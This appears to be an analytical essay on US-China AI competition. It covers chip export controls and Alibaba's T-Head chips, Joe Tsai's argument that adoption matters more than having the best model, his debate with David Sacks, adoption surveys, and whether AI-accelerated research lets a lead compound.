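The V900 is hard to rank against Nvidia's chips. Downing (2026) noted in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* that T-Head had not published even a theoretical number of calculations per second. It is also unclear whether T-Head's link speed counts one direction or adds both together, as Nvidia does in its marketing. If it adds both, the V900 would send only 600 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 900 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

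T-Head also has to compete for factory space and memory. Huawei takes 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 and Cambricon 11%, according to 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*. The Chinese commentary counts 15 AI chip companies on the same production lines. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three quarters of the HBM from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Alibaba's 2027 production therefore depends partly on how much capacity and memory Huawei leaves for others.

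### What Alibaba and Tencent told investors

The 16 November 2026 rule on rented computing power made the question urgent because it threatened Chinese companies' main way of using the best Nvidia chips. Tencent and Alibaba both reported earnings that week.

Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said its cloud business saw no impact because it mostly ran inference, and a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips could do the work, Ganglani reported. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expected delays in training. He also made the prediction most often associated with Tsai, that the controls would "speed up" the development of China's chip industry in the long run because all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips.

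Eddie Wu said the rule would affect Alibaba's products and services in the coming year and that supplies were uncertain. He expected cloud growth to slow before recovering to 50% or more by 2028, and he kept the 2030 revenue target. He also said Alibaba had made more progress with domestic computing power than it had expected. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* reports that he expected Chinese chips to supply a growing share of the company's computing and to become the main source of cloud growth.

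Wu announced that Alibaba was already training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips (TechNode, *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model*, 2026). Chinese developers had usually trained on foreign chips and used local ones for inference, according to Wang Hanxing's *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (2026). Fifteen months earlier, insiders had called Alibaba's test chip unsuitable for training. If the run succeeds, it will be some of the best evidence yet for Tsai's prediction. But DeepSeek's experience with R2 is a reason to wait for the finished model, and Wu made the announcement as Alibaba was preparing to sell shares in T-Head.

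Other parts of the call were less encouraging. Wang Hanxing reported that Wu said Alibaba might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Alibaba would have little reason to do so if it could easily replace the Nvidia chips it rents. Wu expected T-Head's production to ramp up in 2027 or 2028, and the V900's successor, the J900, is due in 2028, according to CFi.CN's Chinese transcript of the call.

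### Would selling more chips keep China dependent?

The American policy figures discussed here disagree about how to respond to this evidence. Only David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has answered Tsai face to face. The others were responding to the same argument made by other people.

Sacks and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, have argued for selling China some chips to keep it dependent on American technology. A developer who has written code for CUDA for years finds it hard to switch, and money spent on Nvidia's chips doesn't go to Huawei. Nvidia would profit from this policy, but the software argument is plausible. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years whenever they can get them.

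Gregory Allen of CSIS supports the controls, but in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by CSIS in early 2025, he wrote that they can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had promised President Xi Jinping that a network of more than 2,000 companies would make China over 70% self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028, and Allen took that promise seriously. He still thinks a temporary American lead is worth having. He also pointed out that Nvidia could not make enough chips for all its customers, so most chips sold to China would otherwise have gone to American buyers.

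McGuire is more optimistic about the controls and considers Huawei's weakness proof that they work. He calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until at least 2028. Sales on that scale would help Chinese AI companies immediately but might never make them dependent on American chips. Huawei would probably still sell every chip it could make, since it already cannot meet demand.

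Beijing can also refuse to depend on American chips. In 2025 it told companies to stop buying the H20, citing security. McGuire thought this was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips. If he was wrong and Beijing was protecting its own chipmakers, American sales could not keep China dependent for long. Sales of the more powerful H200 could have shown which explanation was right, but few H200s reached China.

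### What would have happened without the controls?

Other defenders of the controls argue that the policy did not cause China's drive for self-sufficiency, because Beijing had already wanted it for years. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and launched its *Made in China 2025* programme in 2015. Alibaba founded T-Head in 2018 and introduced its first AI chip in 2019, three years before the October 2022 rule.

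This shows that China's drive to make its own chips began before the controls, but the controls could still have strengthened it. The United States was also putting pressure on Chinese companies before 2022. It cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers for several months in 2018 and put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. Both actions gave Chinese companies a reason to look for local chips.

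The effect of the controls on later events is just as hard to isolate, because no one can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without them. Beijing has discouraged purchases of some Nvidia chips since 2025, so some of the demand for local chips comes from Chinese policy. The worldwide AI boom would also have attracted money to Chinese chipmakers under any American rules.

The answer may differ between manufacturing and design. Without the controls, T-Head could have kept using TSMC's factories, and Alibaba would probably have better chips of its own today. SMIC would have had fewer orders from companies like Alibaba, but better tools. The controls may well have made China more self-sufficient while making its best chips worse.

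## Is the AI race won by adoption or by the best model?

Tsai's other main argument is that a country succeeds in AI when many of its people and businesses use it, whether or not it has the strongest model. This argument doesn't depend on how soon China can make good chips. By Tsai's measure, China could do well with chips and models some way behind America's, as long as it had enough computing power to run them.

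### From Dubai to Turin

In Dubai on 13 February 2025, Tsai spoke mainly about companies. "The AI race is not about who has the smartest kids," he said, according to *Joe Tsai on Alibaba's AI Leadership*, published on Alibaba's news site, Alizila. He expected cheap, specialised models that do useful work to matter more than the contest for the best general model. In a CNBC interview in Singapore a month later, he also discussed countries. Alibaba's summary reports his view that the real contest is between open and closed models rather than between nations.

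At the All-In Summit in September 2025, Tsai defined winning as adopting AI faster. In Hong Kong that November, according to HKU's paraphrase, he measured success by adoption and scale of use. In an interview at Stanford's business school in February 2026, published in March, he said the winner would be whichever society has the most people using AI and benefiting from it.

These definitions can give different answers. A country that starts from almost nothing can adopt AI fastest and still have fewer users than its rival. The Stanford definition also requires people to benefit, which is much harder to measure than usage.

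On 7 October 2026, Tsai told founders and investors in Turin that open source was "the only way to go" if Europe wanted to be independent in AI (Constantin, 2026, *Alibaba's Joe Tsai says open source is Europe's only way to AI independence*). When asked whether restrictions such as the American chip curbs had made Chinese companies more innovative, he agreed. He compared the companies to a child whose family has little money: "If you are scraping all along, that drives you." He had not spoken so directly about scarcity in his 2025 remarks.

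### The exchange with David Sacks

Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, co-hosts the All-In podcast, which runs the summit and posted the recording on 8 October 2025. The account below follows the recording's machine-made transcript, *Joe Tsai on US-China Rivalry, AI's Future, Owning the Nets/Liberty*.

Another host asked Tsai why Americans kept hearing that China was an existential threat. Tsai disagreed with that view, though he said he understood the fear that China's economic and technological strength would turn into military strength. He thought the two countries should compete in business and still work together on the world's trouble spots.

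Sacks answered with an argument he credited to the political scientist John Mearsheimer. No authority stands above countries to protect them, so the safest course for each is to be powerful. Power depends on the gap between one country and the next strongest, so two countries can both get richer but can't both become more powerful relative to each other. Twenty years ago China was too poor to worry Washington, but now it is rich. Sacks therefore wanted the United States to win the AI race and did not want China to dominate AI or chips. He added that he felt no animosity and that, if he were Chinese, he would want China to be the most powerful country.

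Tsai asked to respond and said, "When it comes to AI, there's no such thing as winning the race." He called it "a long marathon" (Telecom Live, *Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai says*). He argued that one model leads for a week and then another overtakes it. He also doubted that AI models have network effects. An online marketplace has them because more sellers attract more buyers, who attract more sellers, until the largest site is very hard to beat. A chatbot doesn't become much more useful because a neighbour uses the same one, although developers do build tools around popular models.

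Tsai said that American cloud companies were each spending about $80 billion a year, and that more of the country's resources should go into adoption. China had embraced open source, and Alibaba had released models with 1.7, four and eight billion parameters, small enough for phones and laptops. Such models make adoption cheaper because businesses can run them on their own machines. But Alibaba now plans a model of up to ten trillion parameters, so it evidently doesn't think small models are enough.

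Tsai's argument was about the use of AI, and he said he was not claiming that China was winning on model technology. He cited a survey in which the share of Chinese firms using AI had risen from 8% to nearly half in a year. He compared AI to air and asked why any one country should have sole claim to it.

The comparison with air works fairly well for open-weight models, because copying one costs almost nothing and doesn't leave less for anyone else. It doesn't work for the chips that run the models, because chips are scarce and each can go to only one buyer.

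Sacks did not reply, and another host moved on to how Alibaba uses AI. The two men were partly answering different questions. Tsai's definition describes how a society benefits from AI, while Sacks was worried about how a state stays safe from a stronger one. Sacks could accept that wide use makes a country richer and want America to lead in that too. Tsai's claim that leads don't last does threaten Sacks's position, because a lead that disappears within weeks gives a country little power. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune in January 2026, disputed a different assumption, that the race has two players and one must lose.

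### Where did the 8% come from?

Tsai did not name his survey. The closest match is from the market research company IDC, which Ma (2025) reported in *AI powering China's industrial evolution* a few weeks before the summit. IDC found that the share of Chinese industrial enterprises using large models and AI agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. If this was Tsai's source, he misstated the first number slightly and applied a result about industrial companies to all Chinese firms.

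The consultancy Accenture published a similar figure that July, from a survey of only 163 Chinese companies, 46% of which were using generative AI. Zhang (2025) reports in *Fewer Than One in 10 Chinese Firms Translate AI Adoption Into Productivity* that just 9% were getting significant value from the technology and 21% could expand it beyond pilot projects. Fan (2025), in *All-in on AI increasingly a biz decision*, described the same 46% as using generative AI "at scale", which is hard to reconcile with the 21%.

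Surveys of this kind disagree enormously. In 2024, the year of Tsai's 8%, the software company SAS found that more than 80% of Chinese business leaders were using generative AI in their operations (Gordon, 2024, *Over 80% of China's businesses already use generative AI*). Much of the difference comes from whom the researchers ask and what they count:

- **Company size.** Deloitte and HKU's *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) calls adoption "nearly universal", but most of the businesses in its sample had at least 1,000 employees. IDC's figure for 2026, over 60%, covers only "leading" Chinese enterprises that have built generative AI into core processes, according to BizTechReports (2026).
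- **Depth of use.** McKinsey's global survey counts an organisation if it has adopted AI in just one of eleven business functions. Our World in Data's *Share of companies using artificial intelligence technology* (2026) points out that the survey did not strictly define "adopted". By that test 88% of organisations worldwide used AI in 2025, but nearly two-thirds had not got past experiments and pilots (CFOtech Asia's *McKinsey report shows AI interest but slow scaling*, 2025).

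The same problem affects comparisons with the United States. SAS asked people in both countries the same questions, and 83% of Chinese respondents used generative AI compared with 65% of Americans, according to Benzinga's Korean edition. Yet North America had the highest rate of full implementation, at 20% (Tech.co's *Study: China Outpacing US in AI Use in the Workplace*). The US Census Bureau's business survey found that only about one in ten firms used AI in the summer of 2025. It includes very small firms and asked about use in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks. That figure isn't directly comparable with Tsai's "nearly half" for China, which is about five times as high, because the two surveys measure different things.

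Individual use of AI has grown very fast in China. The official count of generative AI users more than doubled in six months, to 515 million in June 2025, China Daily reported. In 2026, 89% of online adults surveyed in China said they used AI tools, compared with 86% in India and 79% in South Korea (S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific*, 2026). A Boston Consulting Group survey found that 87% of Chinese respondents often used AI at work, compared with 72% worldwide, according to China Daily.

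Workplace use of AI in China may still be fairly light. Citi surveyed 1,800 people there and found "impressive breadth but limited depth", with little formal adoption in workplaces. Chinese state researchers found that manufacturing accounted for 25.9% of AI applications in 2025, up from 19.9% the year before but still well below research and marketing (Zhu, 2026, *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*).

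Tsai was right that Chinese adoption has been fast, but the evidence that China gets more out of AI than the United States does is much weaker. His definition also has a limitation, because India, at 86%, nearly ties with China on use, yet few people would say it is nearly winning the AI race.

### Has wide use decided earlier races?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers historical support for Tsai's view in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly summarises the two theories he contrasts. In the leading-sector theory, the country that dominates invention in a new industry takes the profits and pulls ahead. Ding's diffusion theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which can improve work in almost every industry. In this theory, the country that spreads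 the technology most widely through its economy gains the advantage, usually over decades. In the 1980s Japan led the world in semiconductors and consumer electronics, but it did not overtake the United States in the information revolution that followed.

Electrification shows why this takes so long. The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with one large motor but kept the old shafts and belts, and productivity barely rose. The gains came decades later, when engineers redesigned factories so that each machine had its own small motor. A company that buys an AI model but leaves its work unchanged may be at a similar stage, which would fit Accenture's 9%.

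Ding therefore thinks that "ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors" matter most. China trains a great many engineers, but he does not conclude that it is winning. In a 2023 article, *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power*, he argued that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy, and that observers who looked only at its inventions overestimated the country.

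Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, cite Ding's book but think China may be years ahead in deployment. They point out that China has more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, 18 fully automated port terminals and DeepSeek models in 260 hospitals. This is good evidence that China can automate large organisations, especially ones the state can direct, but weaker evidence about the millions of ordinary firms that Ding's theory depends on. Ding's finding predates the boom in Chinese AI use and may be partly out of date, although the Citi and Accenture surveys suggest that shallow adoption is still a problem.

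### Can a lead compound?

History may be a poor guide here because AI, unlike the steam engine, can help with the research that improves it. If a company's best model speeds up its research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up the research further. A small lead could then grow until nobody could catch up, even without network effects.

The best public evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's combined index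 of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

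Faster progress at one company does not by itself mean a growing lead. With both companies' progress measured in months at the old pace:

gap after *t* months = starting gap + (leader's pace − follower's pace) × *t*

If the leader starts six months ahead and doubles its pace while the follower's stays the same, the gap after a year is 6 + (2 − 1) × 12 = 18 months of progress at the original pace. If the follower doubles its pace too, the gap stays at six months of progress at the original pace, which the follower can now cover in three months.

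METR did not measure the pace of Chinese companies. Its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, but the drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Chinese developers have some ways to keep up. They can use AI in their own research, and Tsai told the All-In audience that it was already writing perhaps 30% of Alibaba's code. They can also copy leaked or published methods. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it apparently believes rivals could use what it knows. But a company can keep its best model for its own researchers, and weekly changes at the top of public rankings would not reveal that. AI-run research also needs chips for experiments, and Chinese labs are already short of chips. If leads do compound, the export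 controls matter more than Tsai's argument allows.

At the summit, Sacks asked Tsai whether people in China feared an out-of-control superintelligence. Tsai said officials didn't talk about it much because they thought they could control it better than America could. He mentioned that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had predicted AGI in five to ten years, but said it was "probably twenty years" away because a general system must apply what it knows to situations it has never seen.

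Twenty years would leave time for the slow spread that Ding describes, but METR's findings make such a long wait harder to defend. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July. Eddie Wu, Tsai's chief executive at Alibaba, also sounds more ambitious than Tsai. He said in September 2026 that machine thinking could one day be 1,000 times greater than human thinking (Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*, 2026).

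Tsai accepts that model quality matters in business. In the Stanford Graduate School of Business transcript, he calls a really good foundation model "really, really important" in the race among companies. But he doubts that the companies with the best models will stay on top. At VivaTech in June 2026, he said that "pure model companies" seemed to be capturing much of the value but might not in future (Ye, 2026, *'We're all in'*). Whether that doubt is reasonable depends on whether rivals keep catching up or fall further behind.

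### Can rivalry stay military?

At Stanford, Tsai said that AI is a race among companies and shouldn't be one between countries. He compared access to AI to access to water and air, and asked his audience to imagine one country denying another something essential to life. He acknowledged the argument that whoever develops military AI faster will have supremacy, but proposed limiting the rivalry to the military field and letting AI spread everywhere else.

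This could work for some uses. Tsai's example was software that detects early pancreatic cancer, and a hospital in either country could use it without much risk to the other. Governments could also agree on rules for particular weapons.

Civilian and military uses are much harder to separate for general-purpose models. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer fix them or a military hacker exploit them, and the same chips can train a shopping assistant or a system for choosing targets. The H200 rules were meant to draw Tsai's line by forbidding military users, so they require exporters to certify a lot about the buyer. Open-weight models, Tsai's favourite way of spreading AI, make his proposed limit harder to enforce because any army can download them without such checks.

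### How far does Washington already agree?

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan is titled *Winning the Race*, but it shares much of Tsai's argument. It describes slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, as a bigger obstacle than a shortage of models. It also encourages open-weight models, partly because they could become global standards. Sacks was one of three officials who signed its introduction.

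The plan also calls for stronger enforcement of the chip controls and for exporting American chips, models and applications as a package. Sacks has said he would judge the race by market share, with America winning if most of the world runs on its technology. Market share measures adoption, but it depends on whose products people adopt.

If an Indian company starts using Qwen, that is progress for India by Tsai's Stanford definition and a gain for China by Sacks's measure. Alibaba benefits commercially either way. In Turin, Tsai advised Europe to use open models, train them on European data and run them on European infrastructure. If Europeans did that with Qwen, they would depend less on American companies, and China would move ahead on Sacks's preferred measure.
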